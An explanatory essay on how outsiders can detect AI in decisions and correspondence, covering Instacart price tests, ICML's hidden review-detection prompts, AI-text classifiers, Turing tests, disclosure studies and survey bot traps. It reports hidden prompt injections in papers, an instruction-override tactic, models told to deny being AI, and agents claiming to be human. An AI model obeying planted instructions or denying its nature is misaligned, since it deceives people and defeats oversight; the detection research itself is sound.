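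Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025) describes five tests in September 2025, at three Safeway stores and two Target stores. In each test, volunteers put the same 18 to 20 products in their online carts for pickup from the same store, took screenshots of the prices, and stopped before paying. They did this on a video call in four of the tests and together in a conference room in the other. The headline figure is 437 shoppers, but the analysis includes only 193 because the other submissions were incomplete or had mistakes.

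The volunteers saw more than one price for 74% of the products, and where prices differed, the highest was on average 13% above the lowest. One Safeway in Washington offered a dozen eggs at five prices between $3.99 and $4.79. Basket totals differed by about 7%. Nearly all the shoppers at a Target in Saint Paul fell into seven groups, and everyone in a group saw identical prices for every item.

A single customer has no other price to compare with, and if the price is different the next day, it may have changed for everyone. Simultaneous orders from one store rule out time and place as explanations. At a Seattle Safeway, 62% of the volunteers saw Wheat Thins crackers at $4.89, 22% at $4.69, 8% at $4.31 and 8% at $3.99. If shoppers are assigned prices at random in these proportions, two shoppers will see different prices 55% of the time, and a group of ten will see at least two different prices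 more than 99% of the time.

Human recruiters might also score the same résumé differently on different days, so variation alone would not prove that software was responsible. The price groups are better evidence, because store employees probably could not sort online shoppers into seven groups and show each group a consistent set of prices within the same hour. Instacart also confirmed that it ran randomized price tests.

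Consumer Reports' public sign-up page, *Grocery Pricing*, gave the dates of the tests and named Instacart as the target, so the company could have switched off its pricing experiments during those hours. This does not weaken the positive result, but uniform prices would have been weak evidence that Instacart does not normally run such experiments.

Instacart told the investigators that most customers saw the standard price, that only ten retail partners ran such tests, and that it assigned customers at random without using personal data. The volunteers' data fit the last claim because age, race, gender and income did not predict who paid more, though with 193 people the analysis could have missed a modest effect. Target said it had no business relationship with Instacart. Instacart then acknowledged that it copied Target's public prices and added its own charge, and said its tests of that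 charge had ended.

Some of the investigators' rebuttals are weaker than the experiment. In their slides *Same Cart Different Price*, Gardner and Gedye (2026) respond to Instacart's claim about the standard price by noting that 92% of shoppers paid more than the lowest price. That figure comes from the Seattle store alone, and it doesn't contradict Instacart, because the standard price may have been higher than the lowest one. The investigators also estimate that the differences could cost a household $1,200 a year, which they calculate as 7% of a family's annual grocery bill. That would hold for a household that was always assigned to an expensive group, but under random assignment the higher and lower prices would partly cancel out.

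The study nevertheless led Instacart to announce an end to all item price tests within two weeks. Under the change, announced on December 22, 2025, two families ordering the same items from the same store at the same time would see the same prices, though retailers could still charge different prices at different stores. Consumer Reports' *Instacart Stops Pricing Tests on Its Platform Amid Outrage From Customers* adds that partners may still test promotions and discounts on shoppers. This exception matters because the September tests had also found varying discounts. Everyone at one Washington store saw ketchup at $4.99, but the crossed-out "original" price ranged from $5.29 to $5.59. New York's attorney general wrote to Instacart in January 2026 with concerns about how it disclosed algorithmic pricing.

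The study doesn't show whether a person approved the prices, which is the main question for a delegation limit. A pricing manager at the grocery chain may have approved all five egg prices in advance and left the software to decide only which shopper saw which. In that case, the prices might count as human decisions under the ICO's draft guidance. Or the software may have generated the prices without anyone looking at them. Shoppers' screenshots would be the same in both cases. To tell them apart, an investigator would need the grocer's approval records or a way to get the software to produce a price that no manager would have approved.

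## Hidden instructions in papers sent to peer reviewers

In early 2026 the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) hid instructions to language models in the papers it sent to reviewers, then searched tens of thousands of reviews for signs that a model had followed the instructions. It rejected 497 papers as a result. Nobody has published results from a similar test using text hidden in résumés.

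ICML 2026 received 24,661 papers and had 17,886 reviewers. Many were "reciprocal reviewers", authors who have to review other people's papers to have their own considered. A reviewer who is short of time can give a paper to a chatbot and paste in the answer. The organizers see only the finished text, much as an outsider sees only a bank's refusals, but unlike the outsider they control the document the reviewer receives.

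### The two reviewing policies

*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes two policies. The conservative one banned language models at every stage of reviewing. The permissive one let reviewers use a model to understand the paper and related work and to polish their own writing, but not to judge the paper, list its strengths and weaknesses or draft the review. The permissive policy is a small-scale example of a delegation limit, since reviewers may use software for help but must judge the paper themselves.

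Submitters insisted on the conservative policy for 29% of the papers in the main track and accepted either policy for the rest. Among reviewers, 16% preferred the conservative policy, 34% preferred the permissive one and 50% had no preference. The organizers matched papers to reviewers accordingly, gave each reviewer one policy for all their papers, and displayed it next to every paper on the reviewing website.

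Everyone under the ban had either chosen it or said both policies were fine, according to the organizers' announcement of the results, *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026). The reviewers had therefore agreed to the rule before anyone tested them, which a foreign bank or ministry would not have done.

### What the hidden instructions found

The organizers compiled a dictionary of 170,000 phrases and drew two at random for each paper. They then instructed language models to include both phrases in the review, using text in the PDF that a person reading the page would not see. In tests shortly before the submission deadline, most models complied more than 80% of the time.

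The test flagged 795 reviews by 506 reviewers who were under the ban. A person checked every flag, in case the reviewer had noticed the hidden instruction and was only mentioning it. The organizers deleted all 795 reviews. They also removed 51 reviewers from the pool because the test had flagged more than half of each one's reviews.

Of the 506 reviewers, 398 were reciprocal reviewers, and the 497 rejected papers were the submissions linked to them. The other 108 were not reciprocal reviewers for an active submission. Rejecting a paper also punishes any co-authors who did nothing wrong. The organizers acknowledged that some papers would need new reviewers.

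The flagged reviews made up 1.5% of the roughly 53,000 written under the ban. The same test flagged 2.9% of the roughly 34,000 reviews written under the permissive policy, but the organizers took no action on those. The two phrases could have ended up in a review whether the reviewer asked a model for a verdict or judged the paper carefully and then asked the model to polish the review, with the paper attached. The test can therefore enforce a total ban, but not a rule that lets reviewers draft with a model and forbids them to delegate their judgment to it, as most limits on delegation presumably would.

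Many reviewers chose their policy, and those who preferred the permissive one were probably keener on using models to begin with, so we can't conclude that the ban halved the copying of AI output.

The test also missed many people who broke the ban. In an anonymous survey that Kim and colleagues ran in July 2026, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban said they had used a model anyway. The survey excluded reviewers the test had already caught, just under 5% of the roughly 11,000 people under the ban. If the respondents were representative, about 26% of reviewers broke the ban and the test caught roughly one in six of them. The proportion caught may be lower, because people who broke the ban had reasons not to answer or confess.

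Many of the reviewers the test missed had probably done something milder than pasting in a whole review written by a model. Among reviewers who used a model, across both policies, the most common uses were polishing text (74%) and understanding the paper (67%). Agarwal and colleagues say the test may catch only the most egregious and careless cases.

### Why the false positive rate is known

The organizers based their method on *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* (Rao, Kumar and colleagues, 2025), which shows how to limit false accusations without knowing anything about how people write.

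The simplest version extends the earlier example of a hidden word drawn at random from a list of a thousand. For each paper, the tester draws one phrase at random from a list of |W| phrases, called markers, and flags the review if it contains the drawn marker and at most k different markers in total. The limit k protects a reviewer who happens to use a large part of the list.

A person who never saw the instruction then has a probability of at most k/|W| of being flagged. The proof takes four steps:

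1. Take any review that the person might write, and let v be the number of markers in it.
2. If v is greater than k, the rule never flags the review, so the probability of a false flag is zero.
3. If v is at most k, the drawn marker is still equally likely to be any of the |W| markers, because the draw had no influence on what the person wrote. The probability that it is one of the v markers in the review is v/|W|, which is at most k/|W|.
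4. Since the bound holds for every review the person might write, it also holds on average, whichever reviews are more likely.

With 1,200 markers and k = 1, for example, the false positive rate is at most one in 1,200. The third step relies on the draw being independent of the review. This fails if a reviewer sees the hidden text and quotes it, which is why ICML had people check the flags. It would also fail if the tester picked markers to suit the paper, since a tester who chose "protein folding" for a paper about proteins would accuse honest reviewers.

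### Ten thousand reviews at once

A conference needs to control the family-wise error rate, the chance of making even one false accusation. One marker Rao and colleagues tried was an opening such as "This paper examines a critical issue", built from interchangeable words that allow 2 × 5 × 5 × 4 × 6 = 1,200 versions.

Dividing the acceptable error rate by the number of tests, as with the 108 employers, is known as the Bonferroni correction. To keep the family-wise error rate at 5% over 10,000 reviews, each review has to meet a standard of

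0.05 / 10,000 = 0.000005, or one in 200,000

But with a list of 1,200 markers, the lowest possible p-value for one review is 1 in 1,200, so no review could meet the standard, even if a model had written all 10,000. Under the rule above, k would have to be 0.05 × 1,200 / 10,000 = 0.006, which is impossible because k is a whole number of markers. A refinement called the Holm-Bonferroni method relaxes the standard after each accusation, but the first accusation still has to meet the original, impossible standard.

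The correction is so strict because it allows for every honest review containing a marker by chance, when most contain none. Rao and colleagues instead count the markers that actually appear. Let v₁, v₂ and so on be the number of markers in each review. By the third step of the proof, an honest review with v markers has a probability of v/|W| of containing the one drawn for it. The probability that at least one honest review does so cannot exceed the sum of these probabilities:

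family-wise error rate ≤ (v₁ + v₂ + v₃ + …) / |W|

With 1,200 markers, the rate stays below 5% if the reviews contain no more than 60 markers in total. If they contain more, the procedure discards the reviews with the most markers, or the markers that appear in the most reviews, until 60 markers are left. The tester waits until then to look up which marker belonged to which paper, and flags every match. A tester who looked earlier could choose which reviews to discard based on who would be accused, and the calculation would no longer hold.

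The researchers tried this on 10,022 reviews from the 2021 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), held before ChatGPT existed, mixed with 100 model-written reviews that contained markers. Two other types of marker were rare technical terms and invented citations, each combining one of 9,999 surnames with one of 11 years.

| Marker | Number of markers | Human reviews containing at least one | Limit on family-wise error rate | AI-written reviews caught |
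|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening words | 1,200 | 1.2% | 5% | 44% |
| Technical term | 1,000 | 99.8% | 5% | 4% |
| Invented citation | 109,989 | 2.6% | 1% | 100% |

The procedure flagged no human-written reviews in any of these tests. Its power varied so much because it sometimes had to discard matches. About 120 human-written reviews happened to start with one of the 1,200 openings, and AI-written reviews added another 100 matches. To cut these 220 matches to 60, the procedure had to discard many AI-written reviews along with the human-written ones. The technical terms did worse because the average human-written review contained between four and five of them, even though they were the rarest keywords in a set of submitted papers. For the citations, the limit was about 1,100 matches and there were only about 420, so none had to be discarded.

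ICML chose two phrases for each paper from a dictionary of 170,000, which gives more than 14 billion possible pairs. Agarwal and colleagues put the family-wise error rate for all the reviews under the ban at one in 10,000. If they calculated it the same way, the average honest review contained about eight of the dictionary's phrases by chance, or about 27 pairs. With only one phrase per paper, such reviews would have led to two or three false accusations, so the second phrase was worth adding.

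### What text classifiers found in the same field

Other conferences have relied on passive observation. The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, NeurIPS (2026), used a commercial classifier called Pangram to check the submitted papers, but not the reviews, in its position-paper track, which publishes arguments about the direction of the field. Authors had to write their papers substantially themselves and could use AI only for copy-editing and similar changes.

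Pangram splits a paper into windows of text, estimates the probability that each contains AI-generated text, and flags the windows where it exceeds 75%. A paper's score is the percentage of windows flagged. With the default windows of 250 to 350 words, 42.7% of the papers scored at least 90%. The organizers worried that a little AI text could make Pangram flag a whole window, so they tried windows of about 100 words. The share of papers scoring at least 90% fell to 12.7%.

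Neither figure is obviously right. Shorter windows give the classifier less text to judge. When the organizers tested ten papers that ChatGPT had written, all ten scored at least 90% with the default, but only seven did with the 100-word windows. If that 70% held more generally, the 12.7% would correspond to about 18% of papers, and most of the remaining gap would come from papers that mix human and AI writing. But ten papers are too few to be confident of this.

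The organizers used the shorter windows and combined the scores with other evidence, such as whether the authors had declared their use of AI. They rejected 178 papers outright and, for another 123, asked the authors to show through the paper's version history that the ideas were their own. There is some evidence that the classifier produces few false positives. None of 159 papers from a 2022 conference on a similar subject scored as high as 50%, and the classifier flagged none of the uses that clearly complied with the policy, though the organizers tested those uses on only ten passages.

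Pangram, the company that makes the classifier, estimated that AI had fully generated 21% of the ICLR 2026 reviews (15,899) and was involved in more than half. On reviews from 2022, the classifier wrongly marked about one in 1,000 as lightly edited by AI and none as fully generated. At that rate, about 76 of ICLR's roughly 76,000 reviews would be wrongly marked as lightly edited.

These error rates are also based on the assumption that people still write as they did in 2022. Rao and colleagues point out that people's style may change as they read more AI text, and that a reviewer who naturally writes like a model would be accused repeatedly. Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025) reported that ICLR would not base decisions on detectors alone and asked people to look for further evidence, such as invented facts.

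The published percentages measure different things under different rules:

| Test | Rule in force | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICML 2026, hidden instructions | No use of models | Reviews flagged for the two phrases | 1.5% |
| ICML 2026, survey | No use of models | Reviewers who admitted any use | 22.5% |
| ICML 2026, Pangram | No use of models | Reviews not classified as human-written | 47.8% |
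| ICLR 2026, Pangram | Use must be disclosed | Reviews classified as fully AI-generated | 21% |
| NeurIPS 2026 position papers, Pangram | Copy-editing only | Papers scoring at least 90% | 12.7% or 42.7% |

The figures range from 1.5% to 47.8%, even at the same conference and under the same ban. The hidden instructions give a minimum, because this method detects only reviews that kept both phrases from the model's output intact. The 47.8% includes reviews that mix human and AI text, so it may include reviews in which the reviewer wrote every argument and had a model tidy the English. A generated review at ICLR did not necessarily break any rule, because the policy required reviewers to disclose their use of a model and take responsibility for its output.

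Classifiers can't reliably separate polishing from delegation either. According to Kim and colleagues, *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) found that five detectors often classified human reviews that a model had polished as AI-written. But classifiers are harder to evade than hidden instructions. Pangram still flagged about 93% of AI-written reviews as at least partly AI after another program had rewritten them to sound human, although a determined reviewer could do more to evade detection, according to the paper.

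Passive detection works best for comparing groups. ICML randomly assigned some of the reviewers who had no preference to either a ban on using language models or a permissive policy. Pangram classified 48% of reviews as human-written under the ban and 35% under the permissive policy. The classifier's mistakes should affect both groups about equally, so the ban probably reduced the use of models, even though many reviewers ignored it.

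An outsider who saw only the scores and decisions could not have told which reviewers were allowed to use a model. When reviewers under the ban and reviewers under the permissive policy assessed the same papers, their average scores differed by 0.002 points on a six-point scale. In a separate comparison, ICML accepted 27.0% of the papers it had randomly moved to the ban and 26.5% of those left under the permissive policy.

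### Hidden prompts at NeurIPS

NeurIPS adopted hidden instructions for its reviewers later in 2026. Under the NeurIPS (2026) handbook, reviewers could use a language model only on papers where the conference specifically allowed it, and only the model the conference supplied. They had to confirm on the review form that they were following these rules.

Some reviewers found the instructions. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) describes how Sören Auer, a computer scientist at Leibniz University Hannover, saw the hidden text after converting papers to another file format. Auer assumed that the authors had planted it and initially rejected the first paper, but withdrew the accusation after finding similar text in a second paper and reading about it on Reddit.

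It was a reasonable mistake, because some authors do hide instructions that ask a model for a favorable review. Willison (2025) quotes a statement from the previous year's ICML that treats such instructions as misconduct but accepts hidden instructions meant to detect the use of models. A reviewer who finds one may not know who put it there. Auer thought other papers might have been wrongly rejected for this reason. The organizers said they were replying to every reviewer who noticed the text to tell them not to penalize the paper. These replies don't help when a reviewer marks a paper down without saying why. A tester who sends invented applications avoids this problem because no real applicant can be harmed.

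Auer objected more broadly that "a trap that presumes bad faith" damages the trust that reviewing depends on. Nihar Shah, who led the effort at ICML and helped develop the method, replied that researchers had shown "overwhelming support" because they were tired of colleagues pasting in AI-generated reviews without any effort. Shah is not a neutral judge. But peer review also depends on authors trusting that someone will read their papers, and reviewers who paste in a chatbot's answer damage that trust.

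The proof above may not apply to the NeurIPS prompts, because NeurIPS may have given every paper the same phrases. Sara Atito of the University of Surrey reported seeing the same prompt in all four papers she reviewed and in her own submission. If the phrases were the same in every paper, the false positive rate would depend on how often people use those words, and the phrases that The Transmitter quotes include "The claims of the paper", which a person could easily write. The organizers declined to discuss the prompts in detail because that would make them less effective, so outsiders can't check. NeurIPS does not seem to have published how many reviewers the prompts caught.

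### When the test stops working

For the test to catch someone, the reviewer has to give the file to a model, the model has to follow the instruction, and the phrases have to survive in the submitted review. The probability of catching a reviewer who gives the file to a model is therefore

power = probability that the model complies × probability that the phrases survive

If models comply 80% of the time and half the reviewers leave the phrases in, the power is 40%. If later models comply only 10% of the time, the power falls to 5%. The bound on false positives stays the same because it depends only on the random draw, but false flags make up a larger share of all flags as correct ones become rarer. Suppose 10% of reviewers give the file to a model and the false positive rate is one in 1,200. A flag is then right about 98% of the time at 40% power and about 87% of the time at 5% power. At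 5% power, a negative result is almost worthless, because it would lower a 10% suspicion only to about 9.5%.

AI models will probably follow hidden instructions less often in the future. The instructions exploit a weakness that also lets criminals hijack an AI assistant by planting commands in a document, so developers have good reasons to fix it. Some respondents to the ICML survey already called the method obsolete because reviewers and newer models could get around it.

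Publicity also weakens the test, though less than one might expect. ICML's method was public for almost the entire review period and still caught 506 individuals, who either hadn't heard about it or didn't bother to take precautions. Publicity would weaken a test of a bank or ministry far more, because an organization that wanted to hide its automation could have one employee remove hidden instructions from every incoming file.

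ICML could also try out its instructions on the public chatbots that reviewers were likely to use. A tester outside a ministry may not know which model the ministry runs, and so would not know how likely the test is to detect its use. A review is also long and free-form, so it has plenty of room for two odd phrases. A bank that answers every application with the same template would never return them, even if a model had read the hidden instruction and made the decision.

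## Questions put to a suspected machine in conversations and surveys

A bank that refuses loans with a form letter gives a tester little text to examine. If the bank also answers questions by email or chat, the tester can follow up each answer with a question chosen to expose a machine. Researchers have studied how well this works using the Turing test, a game that the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950. In its simplest version, a questioner exchanges text messages with an unseen partner and then judges whether it is a person or a machine.

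### Questioners and transcript readers

Rathi, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans*, compared people who asked the questions with people who only read the conversations afterwards. They used 500 transcripts from an earlier experiment of more than 6,000 Turing tests. The unseen partner was a person in half of the transcripts, and GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, in the other half. The original questioners had been right in 64.8% of these conversations. The 109 students who each read 50 transcripts were right 48.6% of the time, no better than guessing.

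The students recognized real people and ELIZA about as well as the questioners had, so the difference between the two groups came from the newer language models. The students took the most convincing version of GPT-4 for a person in 78% of their judgments, compared with 58% for actual people. The questioners had done no better than chance against that version in the original experiment, and the team chose transcripts in which they had taken it for a person about half the time.

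Rathi and colleagues point out that the two groups came from different populations. The questioners found the game through social media, while the readers were psychology students earning course credit, who may have lost interest by the fortieth transcript. Boredom alone would probably have made them worse at recognizing people and ELIZA too, so I think at least some of the gap is real.

The students also had an advantage over a passive observer of a bank, because they were reading answers to questions designed to expose a machine. However, they could not follow up on a suspicious answer or see how long each reply took.

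But passive methods don't have to rely on human readers. The team also tried a statistical measure of how much more probable each message was than slightly altered versions of it. This measure classified 69% of the transcripts correctly, more than the questioners did. The figure is somewhat inflated because the team chose the cut-off that worked best on the same transcripts.

### Newer models fool the questioners as well

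The advantage of asking questions has shrunk since then. Cameron Jones and Ben Bergen, who also worked on the 2024 study, ran a harder version of the test in which the questioner chats with a person and a model at the same time and must pick the person. According to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, questioners who had five minutes picked GPT-4.5 as the person 73% of the time when it was instructed to play a particular character. Without those instructions, they picked it only 36% of the time, so the result depends heavily on how much effort the operator puts into disguising the model.

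Jones and Bergen later gave 205 people 15 minutes per game. They used GPT-5 because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5. Questioners picked the right partner in 41% of games, up from 27%, but the change of model makes it impossible to tell whether the extra time helped.

Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, removed the time limit and got the opposite result. They put participants in separate rooms at a New Zealand university, and 36 of 37 questioners identified the machine in games that averaged 14 minutes. However, the model was the older GPT-4-Turbo, instructed to answer formally in at most two sentences, which may have given it away. Questioners were also not significantly more accurate in longer games than in shorter ones.

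A Finnish experiment in May 2026 suggests that the model mattered more than how much time the judges had. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected ChatGPT 5.2 to struggle with colloquial Finnish, which is rare in published text. They let the model write its own instructions for passing as a person and set no time limit. After games of 30 to 100 minutes, 47% of the 36 judges were right, 44% were wrong and the rest were undecided.

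| Model | Time allowed | Questioners who were right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, playing a character (UC San Diego) | 5 minutes | 27% |
| GPT-5, playing a character (Temtsin and colleagues, on Jones and Bergen) | 15 minutes | 41% |
| GPT-4-Turbo (Temtsin and colleagues) | No limit | 97% |
| ChatGPT 5.2, in Finnish (Segersven and Henttonen) | No limit | 47% |

In a third of their judgments, the Finnish judges relied mainly on language, treating slang or a missing comma as a sign of a person, and these judgments were wrong more often than right. Judgments that relied on questions about the known abilities and limits of language models were right more often than wrong, but they made up only 24 of the 178 judgments, too few to rule out luck.

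Follow-up questions seem to help a questioner who knows what to ask. *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents* (Mitropolsky, Neumarker and colleagues, 2026) used AI models as the questioners. Claude Opus 4.6 had to distinguish another copy of itself from Gemini 3.1 Pro imitating it. It was right 40% of the time when it could ask one question and 90% when it could ask three or more. Ministral 8B, a much smaller model, did no better with extra questions. Telling one model from another is a different task from spotting a machine among people, and the team varied the number of questions for only five pairs of models. Still, Mitropolsky and colleagues note that people in recent Turing tests used logic or mathematics in only 3% of conversations, which leaves a lot of room for improvement.

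A verifier should therefore not rely on an inspector's instinct for whether a correspondent sounds human. A fixed set of questions that has already distinguished known people from known software would be better. The questions would need to be replaced often, since every model in the table is already out of date.

### "Are you an AI?"

The simplest question is whether the correspondent is a machine. *RealityTest* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, measured how people ask this and how models respond.

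The researchers first surveyed 503 people in the UK, of whom 63% had at some point been unsure whether they were dealing with a person or an AI, mostly in customer service. They then described situations of this kind to 784 people from 49 countries and asked what they would write or say next to find out. This produced 3,152 responses in five languages:

| Type of response | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|
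| Direct question | "Are you human or an AI chatbot?" | 31% |
| Question about the partner's life | "Are you married?" | 18% |
| Request to do something | "Can we video call?" | 11% |
| Attempt to exploit a weakness of AI | An order to ignore earlier instructions | 3% |
| No explicit question | Checking the facts another way, or leaving | 37% |

People were least likely to ask directly whether they were talking to a machine when the situation suggested deception, as in scams and online dating. The researchers suspect that people on dating sites are afraid of offending a real match. A tester posing as a small business applying for a loan has a similar problem, because real applicants don't usually ask whether the loan officer is human, and the question may reveal the test.

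The researchers gave each of 17 text models and six speech models a role, such as a bank's customer service agent, with no instruction about revealing that it was an AI, and then asked the direct questions. The text models disclosed that they were AI between 8% and 92% of the time, and the speech models between 10% and 57%. Rates also differed between models from the same company, with GPT-4o disclosing in 13% of cases and GPT-5.1 in 86%.

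The wording of the question accounted for more of the variation in responses than the choice of model did, at 26% versus 18% for text models and 37% versus 10% for speech. Even Claude Haiku 4.5, which disclosed most often overall, did so less than half the time for some wordings. A tester who asks only once may therefore get a misleading answer from a model that would have disclosed if asked differently.

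The organization that runs the model can also tell it not to disclose that it is an AI. When the researchers added the sentence "Never say you are AI" to the instructions of the six best models, disclosure fell to between 3% and 27%. Claude Opus 4.6's rate fell to less than 5%, from almost 90% when it had no role to play. These figures count evasive answers as failures to disclose, so the models did not always claim to be human. Evasion might be a clue, since most people would just answer the question, but the study didn't ask human staff the same questions.

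In the earlier example, 10% of a bank's decisions are automated. To see how useful the question is, suppose for simplicity that 10% of the bank's correspondence also comes from software, and that one employee in a thousand jokingly claims to be a machine.

| | Software that discloses 90% of the time | Software told to hide it, which discloses 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of software after an admission | 99% | 85% |
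| Chance of software after any other answer | 1.1% | 9.6% |

Asking a suspected machine whether it is one takes little effort, and the answer is very informative if the bank has nothing to hide. If the bank has added a sentence to its chatbot's instructions telling it to deny being a machine, the tester learns almost nothing from a denial. Asking repeatedly helps somewhat. If each question had an independent 5% chance of producing an admission, 50 questions would produce at least one 92% of the time. In practice the chances are not independent, because the same instruction applies to every conversation, so the tester would want to vary the wording as much as possible.

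A denial may still be useful later. *RealityTest* notes that the EU's AI Act and a California law now require AI systems to disclose what they are. If other evidence showed that the bank was using a chatbot, the chatbot's recorded denials would make it harder for the bank to call the failure to disclose an oversight.

But the answer concerns only who is writing the messages, not who made the decision. So, as with AI-written letters, even a reliable answer would not show whether a bank had broken a delegation limit.

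### Trap questions in online surveys

Companies that run online surveys need to know whether their respondents are real people, and they have tested trap questions on AI much more thoroughly than anyone has tested them on organizations. The best-known trap questions are attention checks, which have an obvious right answer and are meant to catch respondents who aren't reading. For example, a survey may ask respondents how often they have flown to the moon in the past year.

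Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, used OpenAI's o4-mini to build an AI agent that took surveys while posing as an ordinary American. For each survey, Westwood's program drew a random age, sex, education, income, state and party, and the agent kept its answers consistent with them. The agent attempted 20 attention checks 300 times each and made ten mistakes in 6,000 attempts, a pass rate of 99.8%.

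Attention checks could hardly have caught Westwood's agent, because they test whether a respondent is reading carefully, and a language model always does. A better test is a "reverse shibboleth", a task that is easy for AI and hard for people. Westwood's tasks included writing code in Fortran, an old programming language, and quoting the US Constitution exactly. The agent, which was instructed to imitate human limitations, declined 97.7% of them.

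Reverse shibboleths also exposed OpenAI's Operator, a program that uses a web browser on its own. In *How to Detect AI-assisted Interviews in Online Surveys*, Martherus, Podkul and colleagues (2025) had Operator take a survey 100 times in March and April 2025. It answered two of the three reverse shibboleths correctly every time and wrote the Fortran program 97 times. Unlike Westwood, the team had not told it to pretend to be human, though most of their prompts supplied a demographic profile. When the survey asked whether it was a person or an AI, it still answered every time that it was a person.

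| Test | Operator | Westwood's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Asking whether it is human | Always claimed to be | Always claimed to be |
| Attention checks | Passed all | Passed 99.8% |
| Tasks easy for AI and hard for people | Nearly always revealed itself | Declined 97.7% |

The reverse shibboleths worked on an agent that nobody had prepared for them but failed on one whose designer, Westwood, had anticipated them. A ministry that wanted to hide its automation could prepare its system in the same way.

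Traps that relied on hidden text did not catch Operator. Martherus and colleagues put an answer in the survey page's code that a person looking at the screen could not see, and Operator ignored it, apparently because it reads the page as a person does. A separate attempt to plant an instruction for it also failed. Testers who hide machine-only text in job applications or other documents will face the same problem if screening software moves from extracting a file's text to reading an image of the page.

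Visual puzzles take advantage of that shift. *Detecting Vision-Enabled AI Respondents in Behavioral Research Through Cognitive Traps* used five known weaknesses in how AI models process images to design survey questions that people could answer at a glance but models could not. These questions caught 97.1% of 526 surveys completed by AI agents, compared with 2.3% for traditional checks. They also flagged 4.1% of 1,007 respondents whom the researchers assumed to be human. Some of those respondents may have been agents, so the true false positive rate may be lower.

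Because 4.1% of people fail the puzzles, most respondents who fail would be people if agents are rare. If 1% of respondents are agents, for example, agents would make up only about 19% of those who fail. A survey company can accept discarding a few honest responses, but a treaty body couldn't base accusations on such results. The puzzles will also stop working as models get better at processing images, although the study argues that researchers can keep finding new weaknesses.

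An outside tester could put a visual puzzle in a document, such as a chart in a loan application, that a person would read correctly and a model would misread. The response would then need to depend on the chart, and a form letter would do so only if the chart was important enough to change the decision.

### How respondents type, scroll and move the mouse

The most accurate checks record how respondents behave on the page rather than their answers. Andrew Gordon of the survey company Prolific and colleagues tried one such check, Prolific's own product, in 2026 for *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*. Verasight (2026), another survey company, says the product looks for signs such as automated scripts, AI browser tools and unusual navigation.

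According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, Prolific's authenticity check flagged all 125 surveys that AI agents completed in a pilot and none of the 124 that people completed. Five agents took the survey 25 times each. One was Prolific's own, and the others came from ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Perplexity. Prolific says in *Authenticity checks* that it also ran other methods on the same surveys, including modified optical illusions and mouse tracking, and that its own check was the most accurate.

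Prolific has a commercial interest in this result because it sells access to survey respondents. It funded the study and employs two of the researchers, including Gordon. Westwood declined an invitation to take part and told Retraction Watch that nobody outside the company can verify the result, because Prolific has not let external researchers use the check.

Even taken at face value, a perfect score on 124 people is compatible with a false positive rate of up to about 2.4%. The sample of agents is also smaller than it looks, because 25 surveys by the same agent are likely to resemble each other.

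The team then used the check in a larger study of 5,200 respondents. Retraction Watch reports that the check flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from most sources, and about 16% of 400 from Amazon's Mechanical Turk. The first figure gives some reassurance that the check rarely mistakes people for machines. If it wrongly flagged 2.4% of people, it would have flagged at least that share of a mostly human sample, so its error rate for the people in this group must be below about 1%.

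The low figure could mean that few agents take surveys or that the check misses well-disguised ones. Gordon thinks the flagged responses mostly came from old-fashioned scripted bots, because their answers were poor. The AI agents the team ran for comparison did better than people on nearly every measure of quality. A separate study, *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, also validated its detection tests on known people and agents, and found large differences among seven platforms.

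Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) provide independent evidence in *FP-Agent*. They built a website where visitors could book a flight, shop and post in a forum. Seven AI browsing agents each completed 1,000 trials, and 56 students completed 546 in total. The site recorded 50 features of how each visitor typed, scrolled and moved the mouse, and 418 details of their browser and computer. The researchers published their code.

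The team trained a classifier on 80% of the trials and tested it on the rest. They measured its accuracy with the F1 score, which is 1 if every visitor is classified correctly. It scored only 0.82 using browser details alone, because some agents run in the same browser on the same kind of computer. Using behavior alone, it scored more than 0.999. Agents tended to paste their text or type it with only a few milliseconds between keys, and they scrolled in sudden jumps. People typed much more slowly and irregularly, and often pressed one key before releasing the last. In a separate comparison, the classifier caught all seven agents, while the bot detection of Cloudflare, an internet security company, caught only one.

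The test trials came from the same seven agents as the training trials, so the near-perfect score doesn't show how well the classifier would work on an agent that wasn't in the training data. Wang and colleagues also warn that future agents may behave more like people. Westwood's agent already imitated human typing and mouse movements, though Westwood tested it mainly on questions, not against a classifier of this kind.

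Passive measurement therefore did better than most of the trap questions. Only the visual puzzles came close, and they flagged more people by mistake. This need not contradict the advantage that questioners had over transcript readers, because the readers had only the words. A survey company can also record every keystroke, because the respondent fills in a page that the company wrote.

### What a verifier outside the organization can observe

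An outside verifier cannot observe how an organization produces its replies. A bank's staff or software process a loan application on the bank's own systems, and the applicant receives only the result. The applicant can tell from an email when the bank sent it and which server it came from, but not whether a person typed it, pasted it or even saw it.

Reply time is the nearest substitute, but a poor one. Operator took 6.6 minutes on average to complete a survey that Martherus and colleagues completed in about 2.5, so a machine can be slower than a person. An organization can also delay an automated reply for as long as it likes.

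A tester who sends many requests can look for patterns across the replies. More than 80% of the ZIP codes that Operator gave were one of three famous ones, such as 90210 in Beverly Hills, and it overwhelmingly named vanilla or chocolate as its favorite ice cream. No single answer was suspicious, but 100 different people would not have given such similar answers. Replies from a ministry that supposedly has dozens of officers might also be suspiciously alike. But officers who follow the same manual or use the same templates also write similar replies, so the tester would need to compare the ministry with one where people are known to make the decisions.

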